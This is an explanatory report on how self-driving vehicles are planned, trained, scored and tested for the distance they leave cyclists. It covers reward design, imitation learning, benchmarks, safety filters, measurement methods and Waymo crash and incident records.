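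But a simple sum can disadvantage the cyclist. Suppose three cars are behind the self-driving car in the earlier example, and each loses five seconds if the self-driving car waits to turn. With λ equal to 1, the total loss from waiting is now 20 points, while the loss from turning ahead of the cyclist is still only 6.2, so the car turns across the cyclist's path. If the planner instead compares the largest loss to any one person, the cyclist's 6.2 points exceed each driver's 5, and the car waits. The car would also wait if the planner ranked avoiding sharp braking by a cyclist above avoiding any delay to drivers.

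## Learning the priorities from human driving and from rewards

The terms for clearance, delay and courtesy need weights. Engineers can choose these by hand or have software infer them from recordings of human drivers. They can also train a neural network to copy the drivers directly, or let software learn by trial and error in a simulator that awards points for good driving.

### Fitting weights to recorded drives

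Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that drivers already follow a reward function, which is a cost function with the sign reversed, and works backwards from their driving to its weights. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to motorway traffic in four steps:

1. Choose the features to measure. Theirs include speed, acceleration, the time gaps to the vehicles ahead and behind, collisions, and how hard other drivers have to brake.
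2. For each recorded five-second drive, generate other trajectories that the driver could have taken from the same starting point.
3. Use the current weights to calculate how likely the driver was to choose each trajectory.
4. Adjust the weights and repeat, until the model's trajectories have the same average features as the recorded ones.

The probability in the third step and the adjustment in the fourth are:

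$$P(\zeta_i)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(\zeta_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\theta\cdot f(\zeta_j)}}, \qquad \Delta\theta \propto f_{\text{human}}-\sum_i P(\zeta_i)\,f(\zeta_i)$$

Here ζ is a trajectory, f its features and θ the weights. For example, if human drivers brake less than the model predicts, the penalty on braking goes up.

Suppose engineers use this method to learn passing distance in the reference case. They choose two features, the squared shift from the lane centre and the squared difference between the gap and 1.5 m. Of 100 recorded drivers, 80 leave 1.3 m and 20 leave 0.8 m, an average of 1.2 m. With a fine enough range of candidate gaps, the fitted clearance weight is 1.5 times the lane weight, and a planner using these weights leaves 1.2 m. The calculation does not treat the 20 close passes as mistakes. Without them, the clearance weight would be 2.75 times the lane weight and the gap would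 be 1.3 m.

The planner at least avoids the worst passes, because it always chooses the trajectory with the highest reward. Similarly, in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026), the learned planner kept one sideways separation where the human drivers alternated between two. In *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles*, the average pass was 1.69 m and the closest was 0.88 m, so a planner that always left the average distance would avoid passes as close as 0.88 m. But if the average is too small, that planner would pass cyclists too closely every time.

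Huang and colleagues' model couldn't learn a passing distance because it has no feature for the sideways gap, and its candidate trajectories either keep the car's position in the lane or move it a whole lane over. They also set the collision weight by hand, at −10, because this matched human driving better than learning it. Recorded drivers hardly ever crash, so the recordings contain little evidence of how much drivers want to avoid crashing.

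*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a system from the self-driving company Motional that has driven a real car on the Las Vegas Strip. In each scene, a small neural network scores 50 to 150 candidate trajectories. The team wanted it to learn how to follow the vehicle ahead, so they removed recordings in which the driver changed lanes or strayed far from the lane. This filter would also remove drives in which someone moved well over for a cyclist. The candidates all return to the lane centre and differ mainly in speed. Phan-Minh and colleagues list clearances among the subtle behaviors the network should learn, but it can't learn to give a cyclist more room from these recordings and candidates.

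A simpler option is to look up the distance in data from human drivers. *System, method, and computer-readable medium for an autonomous vehicle* (2024), a US patent, matches the road markings, traffic and weather with similar situations in such data, which includes the distance drivers left when passing cyclists. The patent's description covers cyclists inside and outside a bike lane, but its claims, read literally, only treat cyclists outside the lane as a passing situation. The data might therefore provide no passing distance for the cyclist in the reference case.

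### Copying drivers with a neural network

An end-to-end network turns camera images and other sensor data into a trajectory without an explicit clearance term. The basic training method, imitation learning, compares the network's trajectory with the one a human drove in the same scene, then adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

Rare situations have little influence on this kind of training. Suppose one scene in 1,000 contains a cyclist being overtaken, and a network's sideways position is wrong by 0.75 m in those scenes and perfect in all the others. Its average error is only 0.75 mm, which is lower than that of a network that is 1 mm off everywhere, although the second network passes every cyclist almost exactly as the human did.

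Small errors can also build up on the road and take the car into situations that the recordings don't cover (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, *TreeIRL*, 2025). For example, if most recorded drivers moved over early, the network has little data on how to recover when the car is already too close to the cyclist.

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such networks respond to a pedestrian at all. They edited the pedestrian out of real camera images and compared each network's plans with and without the person. They tested six publicly released driving models, three of which combine driving with a language model.

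In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within 1 m of where the person would be. With the pedestrian visible, the plan shifted by at least 0.5 m and gained at least 0.5 m of average clearance in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). The median clearance changed by 3 cm at most. Darkening the images to look like night changed the plans more than removing the pedestrian did. Three of the models planned to drive faster in the darkened scenes and passed 0.24 to 0.47 m closer to the person.

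These results probably understate how well the models would react in traffic. Most of the images in the 787 cases came from a stationary car, but the researchers told the models that it was moving at 4 or 8 m/s. Each plan covered only 2.5 seconds, and the models couldn't correct it as the car got closer. But the models also did poorly on a second set of images, where seeing the pedestrian improved their safety score by at most 0.10, on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.57 for the human drivers. The study didn't test cyclists.

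### Improving the examples

One remedy is to remove every pass closer than 1.5 m from the recordings so that the network doesn't learn from them. However, drivers often pass closely because the road is narrow or a vehicle is approaching from the other direction, so the filter may remove most examples of those situations. Engineers then need to add recordings of drivers who waited behind the cyclist.

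Phan-Minh and colleagues trained DriveIRL to prefer the candidate trajectory closest to the one the human drove in each recording. They first removed candidates that might be unsafe. Without this step, the collision rate in simulation was 3.6% instead of 0.1%.

Another remedy is to give rare scenes more weight. If each cyclist scene in the earlier example counts 100 times, the 0.75 m mistake raises the average error to 6.8 cm, which is large enough to influence training. DriveIRL weights examples automatically with focal loss, which multiplies the error on each example by (1 − P)², where P is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. An example with a P of 0.5 therefore gets 25 times the weight of one with a P of 0.9. The collision rate was 0.1% with focal loss and 0.4% without it. But a careless close pass may also be hard to predict, in which case focal loss would give it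 more weight too, so engineers should filter the examples before reweighting them.

Preference labels can add the cyclist's point of view, which recordings of drivers lack. People compare two passes and choose the better one, and the software fits a reward R to their answers:

$$P(A\ \text{preferred to}\ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

If cyclists prefer a 1.5 m gap to a 1.0 m gap in 90% of comparisons, the wider pass gets 2.2 more points. If only 60% prefer 2.0 m to 1.5 m, the extra half metre adds 0.4 points. The answers depend on who is asked, since passengers may care more about a smooth ride than about the gap.

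Labels also need to include a distance. *DriveFoundry* (2026) gives an example in which a car passes pedestrians and a cyclist at a market. The written reasoning includes sensible advice to shift slightly to the right, drive slowly, and wait if anyone enters the space. But the decision label, a nudge to the right within the lane, is the same whether the car moves 10 cm or 70 cm.

### What a crash costs in points

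In reinforcement learning, a simulator gives the software points for each outcome, and the software learns a policy, or way of driving, that earns more points. A typical reward function gives points for progress and deducts them for collisions, and may also deduct them for leaving too small a gap.

Together these points determine how much risk the policy will accept. Let G be the total reward for each outcome and c the probability of a crash during a pass. The policy is indifferent between passing and waiting when:

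$$G_{\text{wait}}=(1-c)\,G_{\text{pass}}+c\,G_{\text{crash}}
\quad\Rightarrow\quad
c^*=\frac{G_{\text{pass}}-G_{\text{wait}}}{G_{\text{pass}}-G_{\text{crash}}}$$

Suppose the reward deducts one point per second of delay and 1,000 points for a crash. On the narrow road where following the cyclist delays the car by 25.6 seconds, c* is then 25.6/1,000, or 2.6%. The policy would squeeze past the cyclist whenever the chance of a collision was below 1 in 39. Lowering the threshold to one in a million would require a crash penalty of 25.6 million points.

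A penalty for the narrow gap is more effective. Deducting 20 points for a pass at 0.5 m lowers c* to 0.56%, because squeezing past then gains only 5.6 points over waiting. With a gap penalty above 25.6 points, the policy waits even if the estimated risk of a crash is zero.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied the same test to published reward functions. They reviewed 19 papers, ten of them in detail, and nine of those ten gave enough information for the calculation. Seven of the nine reward functions preferred a trip that ended in a crash halfway to leaving the car parked. To compare the reward functions with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted the indifference points into distances:

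$$\text{km per crash}=\left(\frac{1-c^*}{c^*}+0.5\right)\times \text{length of a successful trip in km}$$

For the 200 m stretch of narrow road and the 1,000-point penalty, this gives one crash every 7.7 km. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a policy would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 does.

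This comparison is rough. The human figures include only crashes reported to the police, which makes human drivers look safer, and the estimate for drunk teenagers combines two studies. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing video game, and seven were bound to fail because they scored a crash higher than staying parked. But these problems are far too small to explain a 2,000-fold difference.

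One argument for a low crash penalty is that it helps learning. If the penalty is too high early in training, the policy may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. If the increase stopped short of that value, the policy would remain too tolerant of crash risk.

They also warn against rewarding behavior that is only a means to good driving, such as staying near the lane centre. They found such rewards in 13 of the 19 papers, and one of their examples is a reward for keeping a greater distance from other vehicles. But the gap left when passing a cyclist is partly an outcome in its own right, because a close pass can frighten the cyclist and break the law without any contact. A clearance term for cyclists therefore belongs in the reward.

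They also suggest expressing everything in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, waiting 25.6 seconds costs about 14 cents, so squeezing past would be worthwhile only if the chance of killing the cyclist were below about 1 in 80 million. This limit is much stricter than 1 in 39, but the calculation still leaves out injuries and fear.

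Engineers can apply the same tests to a reward function learned from human driving or preference labels, but Knox and colleagues caution that nobody can fully check such a function without already knowing the right one. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that researchers still paid too little attention to reward design and had trouble resolving conflicts between objectives.

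### Learning to pass cyclists

*Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning* appeared online in February 2026, although it was finished in 2020. Reachability analysis calculates which situations could lead to a collision even if the car does its best to avoid one. A collision here means the car coming within 1 m of the cyclist, and every situation gets a safety value based on the distance between them and their relative speed. A deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-term reward of each action, learns to choose the car's speed and direction using a reward that includes this safety value.

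The data came from a naturalistic driving project in Michigan with about 2,800 equipped vehicles. The researchers tested the policy in simulation on 60 encounters with cyclists that it hadn't trained on:

| | Share of states rated unsafe | Total time | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 39.0% | 253 s | 0 |
| Earlier reachability method | 36.8% | 199 s | 0 |
| New method | 31.6% | 233 s | 0 |

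The new policy was faster than the human drivers and spent less time in states rated unsafe. But the safety rating is calculated in much the same way as the reward, so a policy trained on that reward has an advantage in the rating. The study doesn't report passing distances. If it measures distance from the centre of the car, a car 2.0 m wide would be touching the cyclist at 1 m, so "no collisions" might include very close passes.

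The safety value also doesn't account for a cyclist swerving, for example around a pothole. In the printed equations, the car and the cyclist can only speed up or slow down relative to each other, and neither can steer.

The study presents its model of the cyclist's comfort as its main contribution. The model plausibly treats a car close behind a cyclist as a threat even when the car is slower. However, the researchers trained it on states that the reachability calculation had labelled safe or dangerous, not on ratings from cyclists. They would need to replace those labels to learn what cyclists find uncomfortable.

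### Benchmark scores without a gap

Researchers compare driving models on benchmarks, and developers can use a benchmark score directly as a reward. NAVSIM, one of the most common, replays recorded scenes and scores the planned trajectory. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives the formula for its first version:

$$\text{Score}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,TTC+2\,C+5\,EP}{12}$$

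NC drops below 1 if the car causes a collision, and DAC is 0 if it leaves the drivable area. C measures comfort and EP measures progress. TTC, or time to collision, is 1 if the car stays far enough in time from any collision and 0 otherwise. *WA-JEPA* (2026) explains that the calculation assumes everyone keeps the same velocity. Under that assumption, a car driving parallel to a cyclist never hits them, so the cyclist doesn't lower its TTC score, however small the gap.

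The table compares four plans in the reference case, assuming no other penalties. The last column adds an illustrative gap term, also with a weight of 5, which rises from 0 at contact to 1 at 1.5 m.

| Plan | NAVSIM score | Score with a gap term |
|---|---|---|
| Pass at 1.5 m | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pass at 0.75 m | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Pass at 0.3 m | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Stay behind at 18 km/h | 0.73 | 0.81 |

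A policy trained on the original score gains nothing by passing at 1.5 m instead of 0.3 m, but loses a lot by waiting. With the gap term added, waiting scores higher than the closest pass.

NAVSIM's second version adds traffic lights, driving direction, lane keeping and another comfort term, but no passing distance. *Latent-WAM* (2026) gives its formula and that of another benchmark, HUGSIM, which also has no passing-distance term. The lane-keeping term could even penalise leaving 1.5 m on the narrow road, where the car has to cross the line to do so. NAVSIM's second version also cancels a penalty if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule, as *MORE* (2026) describes, so human mistakes lower the standard. The two collision terms have only two or three possible values, which *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) lists, so adding one of them twice wouldn't make the score sensitive to a few extra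 centimetres.

Yang and colleagues' results show that a good score can reveal little about how a model handles pedestrians. Two of their six models, AutoVLA and DiffusionDriveV2, come from projects that used reinforcement learning. On the second NAVSIM score, they ranked first and third across 783 scenes in Singapore, but fifth and last in the 246 scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path. The ranking in those 246 scenes is also a poor guide to pedestrian safety, because DiffusionDriveV2 came last but had the lowest rate of simulated collisions with pedestrians at 8 m/s on the second set of images.

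### Checking a learned plan with a written rule

Engineers can combine a learned planner with a rule that rejects unsafe plans. In DriveIRL, a filter removes any candidate trajectory that would bring the car within 1.5 m of the road user ahead if the car followed it for one second and then braked firmly. The learned planner then selects one of the remaining trajectories.

In simulation, the filter reduced the collision rate from 0.3% to 0.1%. On an 11-mile drive on the Las Vegas Strip without the filter, the operator took over twice because of undesired behavior. On an 8.5-mile drive with it, the operator took over only in areas where this was mandatory. These drives are too short to show how much safer the filter made the car. The 1.5 m applies to the distance ahead, not to the side, so the filter could accept a very close pass of a cyclist.

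Tomov and colleagues' *TreeIRL*, a successor to DriveIRL, accounts for safety when it generates candidate trajectories. A tree search tries many sequences of actions and keeps a set of promising trajectories, and a network trained on 1,360 hours of human driving picks the most human-like one. The team tested it on more than 500 miles of road. Like DriveIRL, it only follows the lane and controls speed, so it can't choose to leave a wider gap when passing.

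Adding a minimum passing distance to such a filter only helps if some candidates pass wide enough to meet it. In the reference case, candidates that follow the lane centre pass the cyclist at 0.75 m. If these are the only candidates, a filter with a 1.0 m minimum rejects every pass, and the car stays behind the cyclist even though it only needs to move over by 0.25 m. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* recommends generating candidates with different sideways shifts from the route, each combined with a speed profile, which would give the filter some wider passes to accept.

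The learned score can still be highest for the narrowest pass that the filter allows. If passes at 0.8 m score highest because the human drivers in the training data passed at that distance, a filter with a 1.0 m minimum produces passes at 1.0 m. If passes at 1.2 m score highest, the filter changes nothing and the cyclist still gets less than 1.5 m. To get 1.5 m whenever there is room, engineers have to change the score or add a clearance term. A barrier function, which corrects a plan instead of rejecting it, has the same limitation.

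A filter also depends on accurate measurements. In *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, the clearance check selected obstacle points by their distance from the vehicle's centre, and at a corner it reported free space when part of the vehicle was already inside a wall. The planner also used position data that was a quarter of a second old, which caused late stops. In a quarter of a second, the car in the reference case gains 2.2 m on the cyclist. When the team tried to fix the delay, obstacle data began to arrive late instead, and the vehicles hit traffic cones that were not yet in the planner's data. The researchers found these collisions only by checking for contact with the cones' actual positions, because the planner's data couldn't show them.

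## Checking how much room the vehicle gives

A vehicle whose planner is set to leave cyclists 1.5 m may still pass them at 1.2 m, because other terms in the planning objective outweigh the passing-distance term, the steering is slightly off, or the sensors misjudge where the cyclist is. To find out how much room cyclists get, engineers have to measure real passes, preferably with equipment that doesn't depend on the vehicle's own sensors.

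### What to measure

The basic measurements for each pass are the passing distance and the vehicle's speed at that moment. Both are needed because a 1.2 m pass feels very different to a cyclist at 80 km/h than at 20 km/h. Engineers should also record the smallest clearance during the whole manoeuvre. A car that passes at 1.5 m and then steers back too early may come closest to the cyclist with its rear corner, after the two have been side by side.

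The time spent under the target distance shows whether a shortfall was brief or lasted the whole pass. However, like a clearance penalty summed over time, it makes slow passes look worse, so it is useful only for comparing passes at similar speeds.

The share of passes below the legal minimum depends on what counts as a pass. An operator that counted only cars that first moved sideways, as Cheng and Lin did with the Volvo recordings, would leave out a car that stays in the middle of its lane and passes at 0.75 m, which is the kind of pass the test is meant to find.

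A car can avoid close passes by never overtaking, so a fair comparison also has to include the time spent waiting behind each cyclist and the number of aborted passes. Engineers should record where each abort began, because an abort that starts 20 m behind the cyclist is harmless, unlike one that starts alongside.

Cyclists can rate a pass afterwards, and a camera can show whether they braked or steered away. Their reaction can distort the measured distance. If a car is on course to pass 0.9 m from a cyclist, who then moves 0.3 m towards the kerb, the recorded gap is 1.2 m. Comparing the cyclist's position with their line a few seconds earlier would show that they moved. A cyclist who doesn't react may be comfortable, or may not have heard the car if it is electric.

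### Why the closest passes matter most

Suppose two vehicles each overtake 100 cyclists:

| Passing distance | Passes by vehicle A | Passes by vehicle B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | 0 | 4 |
| 0.9 m | 0 | 6 |
| 1.5 m | 60 | 10 |
| 1.7 m | 40 | 20 |
| 2.0 m | 0 | 60 |
| Average | 1.58 m | 1.77 m |

Vehicle B leaves more room on average, but it passes ten cyclists at less than 1 m, while vehicle A passes none that closely. Increasing the distance from 1.7 m to 2.0 m makes a cyclist very little safer, but a pass at 0.6 m is dangerous. If the cyclist's position has a standard deviation of 0.3 m, as in the earlier risk calculations, the four passes at 0.6 m account for about 92% of vehicle B's total collision probability.

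A cyclist's chance of a close pass also rises with the number of vehicles that overtake. If 20 vehicles like B overtake them on the way to work, there is an 88% chance that at least one comes within 1 m.

A test report should therefore give the share of passes below each important distance, as well as a low percentile. The 5th percentile, for example, is 1.5 m for vehicle A and 0.9 m for vehicle B. It takes many passes to measure this end of the distribution. If a vehicle makes n passes and none is too close, the true share of close passes could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about:

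$$p_{\max}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 passes without a failure, up to 3% of future passes could still be too close. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 passes without a failure. The formula is also valid only if the test passes resemble those in normal service. A planner that isn't allowed to cross the centre line may leave 1.5 m in every wide lane and pass too close only in narrow ones, so engineers should report results separately by lane width and oncoming traffic.

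### From recorded drives to real roads

The safest first check is a replay test, in which the new planner takes the place of the driver in a recorded drive and everyone else follows their recorded paths. Engineers can run thousands of scenes after every change to the weights and quickly see whether, for example, doubling the lane weight reduced the gap. They have to calculate the gap themselves because common benchmark scores don't include it.

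The main weakness of replay is that the recorded cyclist doesn't react to the new car. If the car turns across the cycle lane, the cyclist keeps riding and may hit it, even though a real cyclist would have braked. Replay can also make a pass look better than it is. If the cyclist moved 0.3 m towards the kerb because the original car came close, that movement adds 0.3 m to the new planner's measured passing distance.

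Simulation lets engineers change what the cyclist does. They can combine seven positions in the road with four amounts of wobble, four cycling speeds, four lane widths and five distances to an oncoming vehicle, which makes 2,240 runs. A simple model of wobble is:

$$y(t)=A\sin(2\pi f t)$$

Here y is the cyclist's sideways movement, A is its size and f is the number of swings per second. If A is 0.1 m and the cyclist swings once every two seconds, they move sideways at up to 0.31 m/s.

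These runs can reveal sudden changes in behaviour, such as a lane width at which the planner stops waiting and starts squeezing past. They can also show whether the car adjusts to the cyclist's position. With a squared clearance penalty and a clearance weight of four times the lane weight, moving the cyclist 10 cm closer should shrink the gap by only 2 cm, because the car moves 8 cm away. A much larger reduction suggests that another term is affecting the car's position.

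Engineers should also add sensor errors to the simulation, such as mislabelling the cyclist or delaying position data by a quarter of a second. Even then, the simulated cyclist is only as realistic as its model, and fear can be measured only if a real person takes part.

On a test track, the real car overtakes a dummy cyclist on a moving platform. Separate positioning equipment measures the actual gap, and any difference from the planned gap indicates errors in the sensors, the steering or the car's assumed width. Engineers can make the dummy swerve without endangering anyone. But they can do far fewer runs than in simulation, and a dummy may be easier or harder than a person for the car's cameras to recognise. To include human reactions, engineers can use the shared virtual environment described earlier, in which a real vehicle meets a person on a stationary bicycle.

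Supervised driving on public roads is the first test with ordinary cyclists, and an operator is ready to take over. A good operator intervenes before a pass becomes dangerous, so the measured distances leave out the worst passes. Engineers should count every takeover near a cyclist and use simulation to estimate how close the car would have come if the operator had not intervened.

Difficult passes are also rare. If a test car passes a cyclist every five miles, it has to drive 15,000 miles to make 3,000 passes. If one in 50 of those passes is on a narrow road with an oncoming vehicle, the programme includes just 60 of them. The cyclists haven't agreed to take part in a test, which is a good reason to begin with large margins and reduce them only when the results justify it.

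### Measuring from the bicycle

If the car's software overestimates the distance to a cyclist by 0.2 m, the car passes 0.2 m too close but still records the distance it intended. A sensor on the bicycle can check the distance independently.

The usual device measures distance with ultrasound. If it sits in the middle of a handlebar 0.6 m wide, researchers must subtract 0.3 m from its reading to get the passing distance. The device can also miss the passing vehicle's mirror. In the reference case, a mirror 0.25 m long is beside the sensor for less than 0.03 seconds, so a device that takes ten readings a second would miss it in about seven out of ten passes.

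Researchers also have to find the passes in hours of video. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles*, from June 2026, automates this with one camera that faces backwards and to the left. A neural network draws a box around each vehicle, and a tracker follows it from frame to frame. The software checks that the vehicle is moving across the image in the right direction and getting larger, and records a pass when the box has moved far enough across the frame. In video from two trips in Ann Arbor, Michigan, it found 308 of 315 passes and reported no false ones. Another vehicle blocked the view in four of the seven it missed.

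The software can also estimate the passing distance from the size of the box and the position of its lower edge. Over 96 passes, its estimates differed from an ultrasonic sensor's measurements by an average of 13 to 14 cm. This is accurate enough to distinguish a pass under 1.5 m from one over 2 m, but not to prove that a driver left 1.4 m instead of a required 1.5 m. The method uses regression, which tends to pull extreme values towards the average. With an error of this size, a real gap of 0.9 m would typically be estimated at about 1.1 m, so the most dangerous passes would look safer than they were.

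The Michigan data also show how an average can hide close passes. The average was 1.69 m, but a third of the 96 measured passes were closer than 1.52 m (five feet), a common guideline in the US. However, the sensor measured only vehicles within its range, and the road had two lanes in each direction. If the other 219 vehicles all passed at a greater distance, only about 10% of all passes were closer than 1.52 m.

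The researchers tested the camera on one route with cycle lanes, in daylight and normal weather. Its accuracy at night or on fast roads is unknown, and a different camera position would require new settings.

Anyone who uses such equipment to study self-driving cars also needs to know whether a human was driving. BGR's *Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Blocks A Bike Lane* describes a car that was criticized for parking in a Denver cycle lane. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, said a human was driving it at the time.

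### Crash rates of driverless taxis

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) explains that Waymo is the main source of crash rates for driverless taxis because other operators publish little or no mileage. Waymo's latest results, announced on 24 September (Waymo, 2026), cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table shows crashes in which anyone was injured, whoever was at fault.

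| Crash with | Waymo | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |

Waymo calculates the human figures from police records for the same areas. It leaves out motorways, gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most, and adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes. The figures cover all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so the results don't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver.

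The reduction is too large to be due to chance. With nine cyclist crashes, the underlying number could plausibly be between 4 and 17, and even 17 would be 74% below the human figure. An earlier Waymo paper, covering 56.7 million miles, found similar reductions of 92% for pedestrians and 82% for cyclists.

Teoh and colleagues published a partly independent check through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers. They read the official descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. By this standard, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers. The figure covers all types of crash, not just those with cyclists, and the researchers had to rely on Waymo's own mileage data.

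These crash rates don't measure how much room the cars leave, and the two are only weakly connected. The human benchmark is one cyclist injury crash every 4.2 million miles. If those drivers pass a cyclist every ten miles, they make more than 400,000 passes per injury crash, even though many drivers pass too closely. Waymo's low rate could come from wide gaps, quick braking, or routes with few cyclists.

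Waymo's crash counts also exclude some of the harm that a close pass can do. To match police data, Waymo includes only crashes in which something touched its vehicle. If a cyclist swerves away from a Waymo and falls without touching it, the crash isn't counted.

Many collisions with cyclists don't involve overtaking. A report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* describes a Waymo that entered a San Francisco intersection on a green light in June 2025 as four cyclists rode in from another direction. The Waymo was moving at 1 mph when it and a cyclist collided, and nobody reported an injury.

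Crashes are also too rare to show the effect of a change to the clearance term. Waymo had about one cyclist injury crash per 30 million miles, but measuring a few hundred passes before and after a change would be enough to detect a 10 cm difference in clearance.

Waymo's crash tables don't include passing distances. The closest published evidence from self-driving cars on the road is still the 2019 histograms from Boston and Singapore, which combined cyclists with pedestrians and other cars. Researchers could calculate more passing distances from public driving datasets, many of which include cyclists' tracked positions. But people often drove the recording vehicles, so those distances may reflect the driver's habits rather than the software's priorities.

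### Investigations and reported incidents

Recalls don't reveal much about passing distance either. By June 2026, Waymo had issued six, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. They involved school buses, flooded roads, motorway construction zones, a towed truck, and collisions with poles, gates and chains. None of those listed was for passing a cyclist or pedestrian too closely, but a frightening pass without contact may never be reported to a regulator.

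In the best-documented case with a pedestrian, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. The official accounts differ on where she came from. NHTSA says she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV (Fox News, *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck*). The National Transportation Safety Board found that she got out of the last of five queuing vehicles and crossed in front of it (Land Line, *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus*, 2026).

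In either case, the distance to visible pedestrians would have been a poor measure of the danger. The car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) before it braked. With the braking assumed in the reference case, it would need 9.6 m to stop from that speed, but only 4.2 m from 10 mph. A useful test would therefore record how fast the car drives beside stopped vehicles that could hide someone. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a school area at drop-off time.

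A separate problem involves children getting on and off school buses. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Texas officials documented at least 19 cases in which Waymos illegally passed stopped buses. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025. According to Land Line, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus the following month and queried a remote worker about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Testing the planner alone would not have caught this mistake.

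In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 2,895. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The fix therefore didn't eliminate the problem, but it may still have reduced it. The period after the fix lasted almost a year, while the school year had begun only about three months before the fix. To determine whether the fix helped, investigators need to know how many stopped buses the cars met in each period.

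Cyclists' complaints are often about where the cars stop. World Journal's *自駕計程車Waymo頻頻停靠自行車道 舊金山將開罰*, a Chinese-language report, describes a video of a Waymo stopped in a San Francisco cycle lane while a cyclist and a scooter rider go around it. Waymo said it was looking into its pick-ups and drop-offs at that location.

Futurism's *Waymo Has a Bike Lane Problem* describes a lawsuit alleging that passengers getting out of a Waymo opened a door into a cyclist, Jenifer Hanke, throwing her into a second Waymo. The head of San Francisco's bicycle coalition claims that Waymo told campaigners that awareness of cycle lanes was "too high a bar" because customers want to get out in them. Waymo didn't respond to Futurism's request for comment. If the claim is true, the cars stop in cycle lanes because the company puts passengers' convenience first, not because the software fails to recognise the lanes.

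A clearance term won't prevent these incidents if it covers only people near the car when it stops. Engineers should separately measure how often and how long the car blocks a cycle lane, and how close the nearest approaching cyclist is when a door opens. A cyclist riding at 5 m/s who takes a second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 9 m to stop.

Stopping can create risks for others as well. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Six of those 48 happened while the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle, and four happened after it had stopped for a passenger. The review attributes most of the 78 crashes to other drivers, but it relies on Waymo's own crash reports.

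Near misses are harder to assess. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Such cases show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

Even a single near miss can be hard to judge from outside. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* that a two-year-old girl fell on a San Francisco crossing in August 2026, and that her father said a Waymo stopped within 13 feet (4 m) of her. Waymo says the car wouldn't have hit her. The car could have braked gently or made an emergency stop, and only a record of its speed and distance from the girl would show which.

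## Deciding who sets the numbers

Tests can show that a vehicle passes cyclists at 1.2 m, but someone has to decide whether 1.2 m is enough. The company that develops the software now makes most of that decision, within the limits of traffic law. Some cars also let the person inside choose a driving style, and governments are writing rules specifically for automated vehicles.

### What developers have promised

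In December 2021, the self-driving company Argo AI released six guidelines for driving near cyclists, written with the League of American Bicyclists, an advocacy group. *Argo AI releases guidelines for autonomous vehicle interactions with cyclists* (Butcher, 2021) lists them. Under the most important one for a planner, the car should keep margins at least as wide as local law requires, and pass only if it can keep them for the whole manoeuvre. This would rule out steering back too early in front of the cyclist. If the software cannot predict with confidence what a cyclist will do, the car should slow down and, where possible, leave more room.

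The guidelines set no passing distance of their own. In a US state with a three-foot minimum, a pass at three feet (0.91 m) would satisfy them. Where the law requires only a safe distance, the company would decide what distance is safe.

Argo AI closed in 2022, but the idea survived. The League of American Bicyclists' *Autonomous Vehicle-Cyclist Interaction Guidelines* also has six points, and Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since stopped operating, endorsed them. Waymo backs the League's work too, and says it designs its cars to give cyclists at least three feet, often more. Waymo describes a ride in Tempe, Arizona, with a campaigner for the three-foot rule on board, in which the car moved into the far lane to pass a group of cyclists. That was a good pass, but Waymo chose the example, so it may not be typical.

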